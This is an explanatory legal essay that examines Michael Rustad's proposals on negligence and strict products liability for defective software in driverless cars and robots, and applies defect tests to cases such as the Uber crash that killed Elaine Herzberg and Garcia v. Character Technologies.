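# Michael Rustad on tort and products liability for robots and AI systems

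## The law Rustad started from and his earlier case against software makers

Products liability is the American law on when the makers and sellers of a defective product must pay the people it injures. It developed around bottles, power tools and cars, and lawyers have argued since the 1980s over whether it also covers computer code. Michael L. Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Thomas H. Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, proposed in 2005 that software makers should pay when their careless security lets a criminal harm someone. Rustad (2023) proposed in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars* that suppliers of dangerously defective code for autonomous vehicles should pay for deaths and injuries even if they had been careful.

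Both proposals belong to tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Most accident claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict products liability, those who make or sell a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, and the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

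### From a soda bottle to section 402A

The best-known early statement of strict products liability is Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand. The state's supreme court upheld her award on negligence grounds, reasoning that a sound bottle, carefully filled, does not usually explode. Traynor agreed with the result but thought the manufacturer should be liable whether or not it had been negligent. He wrote that a manufacturer can foresee and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. It can also insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, whereas a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. He added that a customer has no practical way to find out what went wrong inside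 a factory.

Traynor's view became law nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a combination saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to give the notice that warranty law required. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that the notice did not matter because the manufacturer's liability came from tort and did not depend on the terms of a sale.

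The American Law Institute then put the rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. A Restatement summarizes the common law and guides courts, but it binds them only where they adopt it. Under this section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" must pay for the physical harm it does to a user or a user's property. The seller must pay even if it took all possible care and the injured person bought nothing from it. According to an official comment, a disclaimer in the sales contract does not defeat the claim.

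### What kept software out

Section 402A applies to products, and courts doubted that code was one. *Software Product Liability* (1990), an article in a Berkeley law journal, treated whether software is a "good" or a "service" as the threshold issue, since makers of products may face strict liability and providers of services do not. Code also seemed intangible, more like the words in a book than the paper they are printed on. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply products liability to the contents of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants, though it remarked in passing that software might be different. In *Rottner v. AVG*, according to LexBlog, AVG argued that its program for tuning up personal computers was a service, but the court, applying Delaware law, disagreed. That ruling concerned warranties under the Uniform Commercial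 Code, the model sales statute that the states have widely adopted, so it did not settle the question in tort law.

The second barrier was the licence. Customers rarely buy software outright and instead accept terms of use. USENIX's *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion* (2013) describes those terms as disclaiming virtually all errors and many of the warranties that state law would otherwise supply. Licences commonly cap damages as well. In *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches* (2007), Rustad and Koenig wanted courts to strike down such clauses where they excuse poor data security. They argued that a skydiver who signs a waiver chooses the risk and can stay on the ground, while a consumer cannot inspect a company's security or bargain over it.

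The economic loss rule bars tort claims for purely financial loss and leaves the injured party to contract remedies. In the leading case, *East River* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected tort claims by the operators of four oil tankers whose badly designed turbines had damaged only themselves. Courts have since applied the rule well beyond tankers. Rustad and Koenig cite a 1994 decision that used it to bar a tort claim against IBM over a faulty disk drive. The usual losses from a computer intrusion (stolen funds, lost profits, misused identities) are financial, so they fall under the rule.

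These barriers reinforce one another. A disclaimer does not defeat a claim under section 402A, but a customer whose loss is only financial cannot bring that claim and must rely on the contract, where the disclaimer applies.

### Negligent enablement of cybercrime

In "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime", published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2005, Rustad and Koenig proposed a new claim against software makers whose careless security makes a third party's crime possible. Vendors would have a duty to build reasonable security into their products and services. A 2012 blog post with the same title reproduces the article's summary and its list of what a claimant must prove: a duty owed by the vendor to its customer, conduct below the standard of care, an injury or loss, cause in fact, and proximate cause. The list mentions only a duty to customers, but under the summary's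 wording vendors would be liable to "consumers and other third parties". Liability to third parties matters a good deal when the software drives a car.

On this account, vendors should carry the duty because they are the least cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. They learn of flaws in their own code before anyone else does. Lawfare's *Bad Code* quotes the 2005 article's complaint that software companies blame skilled criminals and careless users for intrusions made possible by the companies' own poor testing and design. Rustad and Koenig were making a parallel argument about internet service providers at the time. Courts had read a 1996 statute as giving those providers immunity, which protects a party from being sued for a kind of harm even if it is at fault. *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) proposed instead that providers have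 a limited duty to remove or block ongoing wrongs.

How much security is reasonable? Their 2007 article takes its test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank with no attendant aboard. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

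B < P × L.

For data theft, Rustad and Koenig split P into the chance that someone gets at the data and the chance that the data are then misused. Misuse is less likely when a burglar takes a laptop from a house, because he probably wants the laptop itself, than when a gang breaks into a company's website to get card numbers.

In an invented example, a vendor knows of a flaw in its program and could write and distribute a patch for $200,000. There is a 10% chance that criminals will exploit the flaw within the year and a 50% chance that they will then misuse what they take, in which case customers will lose $20 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million, or $1 million. That is five times the cost of the patch, so the vendor is negligent if it leaves the flaw open. If half the customers would never install the patch, it prevents only $500,000 of expected loss, which is still more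 than it costs. But if the chance of misuse is 1% instead of 50%, as with the burglar, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and the vendor may leave the flaw open without being negligent.

The 2007 article reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that encrypting data could cost as little as $6 per customer account, against at least $90 per account after a breach. On those numbers, encryption pays for itself once the chance of a breach passes about one in fifteen. Yet the authors concede that the formula is more useful for analysis than in practice, because courts seldom have the data to apply it. A company cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally lax. Hand had ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting an available safety device, in that case a radio receiver.

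Causation is difficult to establish because a criminal, rather than the vendor, carries out the attack. The claimant must first show that the attack would have failed if the vendor had taken the missing precaution. The court must then decide proximate cause, which is whether the law should hold the vendor responsible despite the criminal's choice. Rustad and Koenig borrow here from cases about unsafe premises. Courts have held shopping centres and other businesses liable for attacks on customers when the owner could have foreseen the crime and prevented it at reasonable cost, and they treat earlier attacks in the same car park as evidence of foreseeability. The Tennessee Supreme Court weighed the foreseeability and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it, which is close to Hand's comparison. A published flaw that criminals are already exploiting is similar evidence that a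 software vendor could have foreseen an attack.

The test case in the 2007 article was TJX, the American retailer from which intruders took 45.6 million card numbers. The defendant was the company holding the data, whereas the 2005 article had targeted the company that wrote the software. The 2007 article also notes that a developer may be sued alongside the data holder over a flaw in its code.

Rustad later argued for strict liability, but his earlier argument against software makers relied on negligence, most likely because of the kind of harm involved. Section 402A covers physical harm, and data theft causes little of it, so strict products liability would have been a poor fit even if courts had agreed that code was a product. The premises cases were also negligence cases. There is also an economic argument for limiting strict liability. In *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009),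 Beard and colleagues argue that it may suit software built into a machine but fits badly where users choose and maintain the software themselves. The choice remains open among scholars, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little consensus on it.

### Objections to the enablement tort

The most serious objection to holding the vendor liable is that the criminal did the harm. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) do not discuss software in particular, but they reject the broader idea of "enabling torts" on which such a claim depends. They argue that the Third Restatement treats a later wrongdoer mainly as a reason to divide up the damages, while courts in decided cases first ask whether the defendant had a duty to protect this victim and whether its carelessness counts as a legal cause. Rustad and Koenig had already offered a reply of sorts by pointing out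 that courts once refused to make property owners pay for crimes by strangers, then abandoned that rule on grounds of fairness and because the owner was the least cost avoider. That precedent supports claims by the vendor's own customers more easily than claims by strangers, because a mall owner has invited the shopper in, while a software company may have had no dealings with the people a hacker reaches through its code.

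The other worry is cost. Lawfare agrees with Rustad and Koenig that vendors should not leave all the losses to users, but warns that liability without realistic limits could crush the industry, because one flaw may expose millions of computers to attack. The Hand formula partly limits liability, since a vendor that takes every cost-justified precaution owes nothing, but it does little to limit what a vendor owes if it misses one. Rustad and Koenig's case against the economic loss rule has a similar gap. They argue that the rule makes sense only where the victim has a contract remedy, and that one-sided licences have usually taken that remedy away. This answers one justification for the rule, but not another that they acknowledge, the fear of liability out of all proportion to the fault.

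Courts had not been persuaded by 2007. Claimants whose data had been stolen kept losing at an even earlier stage because they could not show a present injury. In *Guin v. Brazos*, a lender had let an employee keep unencrypted customer records on a laptop. Thieves stole the laptop, and the lender notified some 550,000 people. A customer sued and lost because there was no evidence that anyone had looked at his file.

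### Hacked cars and robots

Much of this changes when the hacked computer can move. Rustad warns that criminals could break into a driverless car and endanger passengers and pedestrians by overriding its settings, speeding it up or throwing it into reverse. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had already demonstrated the danger in 2015, when they took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway from miles away. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

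In that article, Rustad proposes strict liability for defective code. He had extended negligent enablement to stolen trade secrets in a 2006 article. He and Koenig did not apply it to hacked cars or robots themselves, but that extension is fairly easy to infer from their work. Suppose the maker of a delivery robot has known for six months that outsiders can send it steering commands, and an intruder uses the flaw to run it into a pedestrian, breaking her leg. Because she has a physical injury, neither the economic loss rule nor the present injury requirement bars her claim. She never accepted a licence, so its disclaimers should not bind her. Breach is easier to show than in the data cases because no second step of misuse has to follow the intrusion, and the loss may include a death. If the potential loss is $10 million and a patch costs $200,000 (invented figures again), a chance of attack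 above 2% is enough to show breach.

The pedestrian must still establish duty and causation. The premises cases help her least on duty, because she is a stranger to the maker, although negligence law has long let bystanders sue the makers of carelessly built cars. To prove causation, she must show that the intruder got in through the neglected flaw and not by another route, such as a password stolen from the robot's operator. The maker probably has the records that would show this.

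The tort's boundary is another difficulty. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, objects to proposals that make developers liable for security flaws but not for other software flaws, a distinction he finds unclear and inconsistent with the rest of tort law. The distinction looks especially odd for machines that move. A pedestrian struck because a hacker sent the robot a false command could sue for negligent enablement, while one struck because the robot's own code misread a kerb would need a different claim.

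## Who should pay when the software of an autonomous machine injures someone

If a robot hits a pedestrian because its own code misread a kerb, there is no criminal to blame, so she needs a legal claim based on the code itself. Rustad proposes such a claim for driverless cars, under which companies that supply software components would be strictly liable when dangerously defective code kills or injures someone. Vehicle makers, distributors and retailers would be liable alongside them, and none of them could use a licence to disclaim warranties or cap damages. Rustad wants courts to do this by applying existing products liability rules.

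The liability would be strict, but an injured passenger or bystander would still have to prove that a defect made the car unreasonably dangerous, that the car already had the defect when its owner received it, that the defendant made or sold the car, and that the defect caused the harm. The car must also have been used in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the occupant must not have overridden a safety feature that would have prevented the accident. The requirement that the defect exist on delivery suits software badly, because a maker can introduce a flaw years later in an online update. For updates, Rustad writes of a duty of care, which is a concept from negligence rather than strict liability.

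Part of the proposal is already law. A car is a product whatever controls it, so a carmaker can be strictly liable today for a car with defective braking software. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars*, a 2014 policy paper that Rustad quotes with approval, predicted that existing precedents would enable the legal system to cope with automated vehicles. Rustad adds a direct claim against the company that wrote the code.

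### How much of the danger comes from software

Rustad expects software to cause a disproportionate share of accidents once people stop driving. He starts from a federal survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, which traced the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%. The critical reason is only the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, so the survey is weak evidence of how many of those crashes a computer would have avoided.

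Rustad draws his evidence about the software itself from California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the human tester needs to take over. Companies reported 3,696 of them in 2020. Lyft gave four reasons for its 122: the car failed to detect an object correctly, planned an unwanted manoeuvre, relied on a map that did not match the road, or had a software fault. The causes of Apple's 129 included misread traffic signals and wrong predictions about parked vehicles. He concludes that software problems caused more disengagements than mistakes by the safety drivers did.

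A disengagement is not an accident, and some of these reflect little more than awkward driving. Some of the 114 that AImotive reported happened when its car was joining or leaving a freeway at the posted speed, which was too slow or too fast for the traffic around it. One of Apple's categories was the safety driver's discomfort with what the car planned to do. Rustad does not break down the 3,696 disengagements by cause or say how many miles the cars drove. California had also received 308 collision reports by May 2021, which would be more relevant, but he does not analyse what caused those collisions.

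His other source is *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), in which Joshua Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in two widely used driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. About 16% were build errors, which stop a program from being compiled or installed. Another 11% were "crashes", meaning that the program stopped, not that the car hit something. Wrongly implemented algorithms did affect driving, causing 17 errors in lane positioning, 15 in speed control and 19 in predicted trajectories, together about a tenth of the sample. But the researchers found that bugs with explicit safety or security symptoms were very rare. Their study also cannot show that software fails more often than brakes or tyres, because they collected only software bugs.

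Rustad therefore claims more than his data show when he concludes that defective software design causes most disengagements and accidents. His proposal doesn't depend on that claim. When software does all the driving, it will usually be the cause of bad driving, and each claimant would still have to prove a defect in her own case, however rare defects turn out to be.

### What each party would bear

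The software supplier would lose the most protection. Suppose a company sells an object-recognition program to a carmaker, and a car hits a cyclist because a defect kept the program from recognizing the cyclist. The cyclist could sue the software company directly, and the company would owe damages no matter how thoroughly it had tested the program.

The carmaker would be liable for the finished vehicle, including the code it bought from suppliers. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were in autonomous mode.

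Distributors and dealers would be liable too, even if they could not have found the flaw. Rustad relies on older cases such as *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), in which California's supreme court called retailers an integral part of the enterprise that should bear the cost of injuries.

Rustad says much less about fleet operators. He quotes a lawyer's prediction that a motorist hit by a driverless taxi may sue both the fleet company and the manufacturer, and that either company may then bring a claim against the other. This leaves a gap, because Rustad expects the first fully autonomous vehicles to be driverless taxis, with customers buying rides instead of cars. A company that writes its own software, runs its own fleet and never sells a car does not fit easily into a chain of manufacturers, distributors and retailers. A court could still treat such a company as a manufacturer, but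 Rustad does not make that argument.

Rustad finds it hard to hold private owners of autonomous cars liable unless they agreed, when they bought the car, to bear the risk of all harm, whatever its cause. Yet he also writes that the operator's insurer will probably be liable when an autonomous vehicle is at fault. The two statements are compatible if the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the manufacturer, though he does not explicitly describe this recovery.

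A human driver would remain liable for human mistakes during the transition to full autonomy. Rustad says courts will have to determine whether the driver overrode the computer, whether the driver was paying enough attention, and whether the computer gave a timely alert. A passenger in a fully driverless car will nearly always be a claimant, not a defendant. However, a passenger who doesn't wear a seat belt may recover less than full damages if the belt would have reduced the injuries. Rustad suggests that the car should not move until everyone has fastened their seat belt.

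### Defences that depend on a driver

Manufacturers traditionally defend against products liability claims by blaming the user. Assumption of risk applies when someone knew of a danger and accepted it. Misuse covers uses the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. Contributory negligence is the claimant's own carelessness, which in most states now reduces damages in proportion to their share of the fault.

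Rustad expects all three defences to fade in fully driverless cars. A passenger with no steering wheel cannot drive carelessly and has few ways to misuse the car. She also cannot accept a risk she does not understand, and he thinks few passengers will understand the software.

The three defences still apply where the human is responsible for part of the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Rustad thinks that ignoring the instruction to monitor the road in a Level 2 car, as a Tesla driver did before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, would probably support any of the three defences.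 If a jury valued such a claim at $1 million and put 40% of the fault on the driver, the family would typically recover $600,000.

This reasoning covers only people inside the car. A pedestrian who steps out from between two parked vans is as careless in front of a driverless car as in front of any other, and the manufacturer will still use that carelessness as a defence. It can also point to poor maintenance. Rustad warns that a slight collision may damage a key sensor and that people who keep using the car afterwards will create a danger.

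### Carmaker or software supplier?

Rustad's main economic argument is that the least cost avoider should be liable, but he identifies two different parties as that avoider. When discussing warnings, he names the software designer, because consumers can neither understand nor correct the code. He later names the car's manufacturer, but the remark he quotes in support is about "the manufacturer of the self-driving software", which is the software supplier unless the carmaker writes its own code.

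In both passages, Rustad compares the industry with people on the road, and he is plainly right on that comparison, since cyclists cannot fix a car's software. But he does not compare the carmaker with its supplier in either passage. He quotes a definition that would allow this, from a 1972 article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff. Under that definition, if accident costs were placed on a party at random, and bargaining and information were free, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever that party would find it most worthwhile to pay to change their behaviour.

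In an example with invented figures, a flaw in a supplier's program will cause $10 million of injuries. The supplier can correct the code for $1 million, while the carmaker can guard against the flaw by adding a sensor to every car, for $6 million. The supplier is therefore the least cost avoider, and a carmaker that had to bear all the losses would pay it up to $6 million to fix the code. In a second case, the program works as specified, but the carmaker has mounted a camera where the bumper blocks part of its view. The carmaker is now the least cost avoider, because moving the camera costs $500,000 and rewriting the program to cope costs $5 million.

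Who should pay depends on where the flaw lies, and an injured person seldom knows that at the outset. This uncertainty is a better argument for Rustad's proposal than the one he gives. If both companies are liable to her, she can sue either and leave them to divide the bill. She can also still be compensated if the supplier is a small firm with no money. The drawback is a second dispute, between the companies, over their shares. Rustad accepts that dividing liability will be complicated where a carmaker, a hardware vendor, a software licensor and a mobile network have all contributed.

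### His other reasons

Traynor's argument that a manufacturer can insure against the cost of injuries and spread it applies to software with little change. If a defect causes $50 million of injuries across 500,000 cars, an extra $100 on each car pays for them. But ordinary motor insurance also spreads losses, so spreading alone does not justify making the manufacturer pay. The least-cost argument is needed too, which holds that whoever can reduce the injuries at the least cost should pay for them.

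Strict liability would also relieve claimants of proving carelessness. A California court called it a "short cut" for cases where negligence may be present but is hard to prove. It helps less with code than it did with soda bottles, because the claimant must still prove a defect, usually through an expert. Lawyers at a 2018 conference that Rustad cites thought few experts could understand automotive code. He concedes that hiring one may cost more than repairing the car, which would leave strict liability useful mainly for deaths and serious injuries.

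Rustad argues that making every seller liable encourages dealers to choose reputable manufacturers. His source is *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), in which a New Mexico appeals court was more skeptical of the idea than he is. The court saw little reason to ease the burden of proof against a distributor over a design defect, because distributors ordinarily have no part in the design. A bug in every copy of a program is usually a design defect. Rustad's case for making every seller liable is therefore weakest for dealers, though including them does help a victim when the manufacturer is bankrupt or abroad.

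The *Parker* court also reported scepticism about whether strict liability makes manufacturers more careful. Rustad acknowledges this but credits products liability with giving cars safer fuel tanks, stronger roofs and airbags. His abstract credits federal safety standards with collapsible steering columns. Lawsuits and regulation changed cars over the same decades, and his article does not separate their effects.

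Rustad makes two arguments from fairness. The first is that a buyer relies on the manufacturer's expertise, so the manufacturer should bear the loss even if it was not at fault. This doesn't apply to an injured pedestrian, who relied on nobody. The second is that those who create a risk and profit from it should pay for the injuries. This gives the pedestrian a good claim against the manufacturer, but also against the fleet operator, since a taxi company earns money from every mile its cars drive. On fairness alone, Rustad should have said more about operators.

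### Beyond cars

Rustad's formal proposal covers only driverless cars. In his policy discussion, however, he writes that it is time to hold software makers accountable, now that software is in connected cars, drones and other products that can kill or seriously injure people. He also quotes a passage about delivery drones and networked medical devices.

Extending the proposal to a delivery robot takes only a small inference, because the robot causes physical injury and much of the risk falls on strangers who cannot inspect its code. The extension is harder to justify for a surgical robot because a trained surgeon controls it, which again raises arguments about the user's conduct. It is harder still to justify for a chatbot, which doesn't physically move anything and whose output usually leads to injury only through a person's own decision.

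### Whether software and AI are products in December 2026

When Rustad wrote, he could find no reported decision that held a software maker strictly liable for defective software. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property but also includes other things that are distributed and used similarly enough, so it could cover software. The case in which American courts have gone furthest toward strict liability for software involved a chatbot.

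In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's holding that the app is a product when the claim concerns defects in the app itself, but not when it concerns the ideas or expressions inside it.

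The same order is relevant to Rustad's software supplier. Garcia had also sued Google, alleging that it contributed the underlying model and helped substantially to build it into the app. The judge let her proceed against Google as a component manufacturer. A company that supplies driving software to a carmaker is in a similar position, and the case against it is easier in one respect, because the finished item is a car, which is clearly a product.

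The order has limited weight as precedent. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and one trial court's ruling does not bind another. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the order. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautioned that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) more confidently describes the order as an extension of the reasoning in the social media addiction cases, where platforms had argued that they were services. It finds that courts in both kinds of case looked at how the software functions and how its makers designed it.

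Congress could settle this question nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. The new Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It comes close to Rustad's proposal. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. The directive is more lenient toward dealers than Rustad would be, normally holding them liable only if they fail to identify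 a responsible company or their own supplier.

Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a faulty update or a missing security update can also make the manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The economic loss rule in America makes roughly the same distinction.

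A directive takes effect through national laws. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes the law, an injured Austrian cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

In Europe, national law still governs claims based on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Later that month, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI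 liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers disagreed over whether to revive such rules.

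## How the tests for a defect would apply to autonomous machines

Even after a court accepts that code is a product, the injured person has to prove that it was defective. The Third Restatement (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable danger. Many courts also use the malfunction doctrine, which lets them infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the flaw. Rustad applies each of these to driverless cars and finds that some suit software much better than others.

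The death of Elaine Herzberg is a useful case for applying these tests. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was testing in autonomous mode hit and killed her. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her nearly six seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. About 1.3 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 43 mph, the system determined that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking in autonomous mode, and the system did not alert the backup driver, who was looking down at her phone.

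Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks, so no court applied any of the tests. To impose strict liability, a court would also have had to treat Uber as a seller, even though Uber had not sold the car to anyone.

### One bad copy

Rustad borrows his example of a manufacturing defect from the Brookings paper. A carmaker normally ships well-tested braking software, but one car leaves the factory with a prototype version that contains a flaw. If the flaw causes a crash, the carmaker is liable no matter how careful it was. The claimant can prove the defect by comparing that car's code with the code in the other cars.

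Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, and Rustad sees no difficulty in applying it. It will probably matter less for software than for physical parts, though, because copies of a program are normally identical. His real examples are all physical defects from 2018, such as 293 Subarus with missing spot welds. The nearest software equivalents would be a corrupted update or a sensor that a technician miscalibrated. Herzberg's family could not have used this theory, because the Volvo did what Uber had set it up to do.

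Robots that keep learning after their sale are a harder case, which Rustad does not discuss. Two identical warehouse robots may behave differently after a year in different buildings. If one starts passing too close to people, its maker can argue that learning was part of the intended design, and the claim becomes one of defective design.

### Warnings to people who cannot act on them

Rustad concludes that failure to warn fits driverless cars poorly, because a passenger warned that the car handles badly on ice can do little except get out, while a driver could slow down. Yet he also says it would be relatively easy to show warnings on a screen and keep the car from moving until the occupants had acknowledged them.

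The two positions are compatible only for warnings that help a passenger decide whether to ride. A passenger warned that a taxi's sensors work poorly in heavy snow can take the train, but she can do nothing with a warning that the software sometimes fails to recognize cyclists. A drawback Rustad does not mention is that the compulsory tap gives the manufacturer a record that she knew of the danger, which could revive assumption of risk, a defence he expects to fade. His best answer would be his own observation that few passengers understand the software, so a tap proves little about what they accepted.

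Warnings on a car's screen don't help people outside the car, such as Herzberg, who would never have seen them. Liability for poor warnings is also not very strict. Rustad describes the Third Restatement's rule on warnings as close to negligence because it covers only foreseeable dangers.

Warnings matter more where a human shares the driving, but the crash at Williston, Florida, in May 2016 suggests they may achieve little. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died when the car went under the trailer. The owner's manual had 52 warnings and six cautions in its section on driver assistance, and it told drivers never to depend on these features for their safety.

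Rustad treats Williston mainly as a case of a driver who ignored instructions, but the Safety Board finding he quotes was broader. The Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods. A lawyer for that driver's family could have used the finding to argue that a fifty-third warning would have been useless and that Tesla should have changed the design.

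### What should people expect of a driverless car?

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectation test, which comes from section 402A, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Rustad thinks this test suits driverless cars poorly because few consumers know how the cars work, and it is unclear whether they should expect a car that never crashes or something less while the technology is new. He adds that courts have hesitated to use the test even for ordinary cars.

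Complexity may be less of an obstacle than Rustad supposes. He cites *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) for the wording of the consumer-expectations test, but California's supreme court also explained in that case when to use it. Drivers who cannot explain how a fuel system works can still reasonably expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight. The court reserved the test for failures of that kind and left technical questions, such as how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, to a weighing of risks and benefits.

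Herzberg's case is closer to the exploding car. Jurors don't need to understand object classification to think that a car should brake for a person walking a bicycle across an open road. Uber would have replied that it was dark and that a human driver might have hit her too, as the police first suggested. That is an argument about what to expect, and a jury can follow it. The test works less well where every option was dangerous, as when a car must choose between braking in front of a lorry and swerving towards a kerb.

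Rustad prefers the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In his version, a design fails if avoiding the hazard would foreseeably have cost less than the value of the safety gained. He would make the software designer show that a self-driving car had enough redundancy to cope with complex driving conditions.

Uber would have struggled to pass this test. It had disabled emergency braking to keep the car from braking erratically. This had a benefit, since needless stops can cause rear-end collisions. But at 43 mph the Volvo covered about 25 metres in its last 1.3 seconds, close to the distance a car needs to stop from that speed on a dry road, so full braking would at least have made the impact much slower. Slowing down several seconds earlier for an unidentified object in the road would probably have prevented the collision.

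### The alternative design and how strict the liability remains

The Third Restatement adds to the risk-utility test by requiring the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, practicable design the maker could have used. Rustad calls this a retreat to negligence and a variant of the Hand formula.

He relies on three state supreme courts that refused to adopt the requirement. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), Connecticut's court found that only eight states required an alternative design. Sixteen treated it as one factor among several, six did not require it, and three made the manufacturer prove that its product was not defective. In *Delaney v. Deere* (2000), the Kansas court objected that the Third Restatement "goes beyond the law" instead of summarizing it. Wisconsin's court held in *Green v. Smith & Nephew* (2001) that the manufacturer of a dangerously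 defective product, not the injured consumer, should bear the cost of the product's risks.

*Green* only partly supports Rustad's position, however. The Wisconsin court applied only the consumer expectation test, so it rejected both the test Rustad prefers and the one he opposes. In 2011, Wisconsin's legislature overrode the decision and wrote the alternative design requirement into statute. Rustad's claim that most states do not impose this requirement rests largely on surveys from the 1990s.

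Herzberg's family could have met the requirement easily, because Uber had switched off an obvious alternative. The requirement would be much harder to meet where a trained model misjudges a scene, because no engineer can point to a faulty line of code, and the safer alternative may be a differently trained model that the claimant would have to pay someone to build and test.

Rustad's liability would not be very strict if design cases are decided by weighing risk against benefit. He criticizes the Third Restatement because it reduces to Hand's comparison, but his own version of the risk-utility test compares the same quantities. Suppose a second braking computer would cost $300 per car across 100,000 cars, or $30 million, and would prevent $50 million of injuries. The design without it would be defective under his test, and a company that knew those figures would also be negligent for leaving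 it out.

The main difference appears when nobody can say how many injuries the second computer would prevent. California has held since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Without that evidence, the manufacturer loses in California, but the claimant loses in states where she carries the burden. Rustad evidently wants something like California's rule, but only three states in the Connecticut count put the burden on the manufacturer. Elsewhere in his article, he also assumes that claimants will need an expert to show a reasonable alternative design, even though he rejects that requirement.

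In many states, liability for a defective design is still strict in some respects. A disclaimer does not defeat the claim, and a dealer that had no part in the design can still be liable for it, although a number of states now protect such dealers by statute. But for the company that wrote the code, a strict liability claim over a bad design will often be much like a negligence claim that is easier to prove.

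### Inferring the defect from the failure

Claimants can avoid the design tests by using the malfunction doctrine. They must show that the product malfunctioned during proper use and that nobody had altered or misused it in a way that probably caused the malfunction. (Rustad twice leaves the "not" out of the last condition, which reverses its meaning, but a passage he quotes states it correctly.) He thinks the doctrine would relieve people injured by autonomous vehicles of a difficult burden, and notes that Nebraska's supreme court adopted it in 2019.

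Judges already sometimes treat a malfunction as a sign of a design defect. In *Izzetov v. Tesla* (2020), the powered door of a Model X trapped a child's finger, and rescuers took two hours to free her. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the family's design claim, inferring a possible defect from the allegation that a part had malfunctioned.

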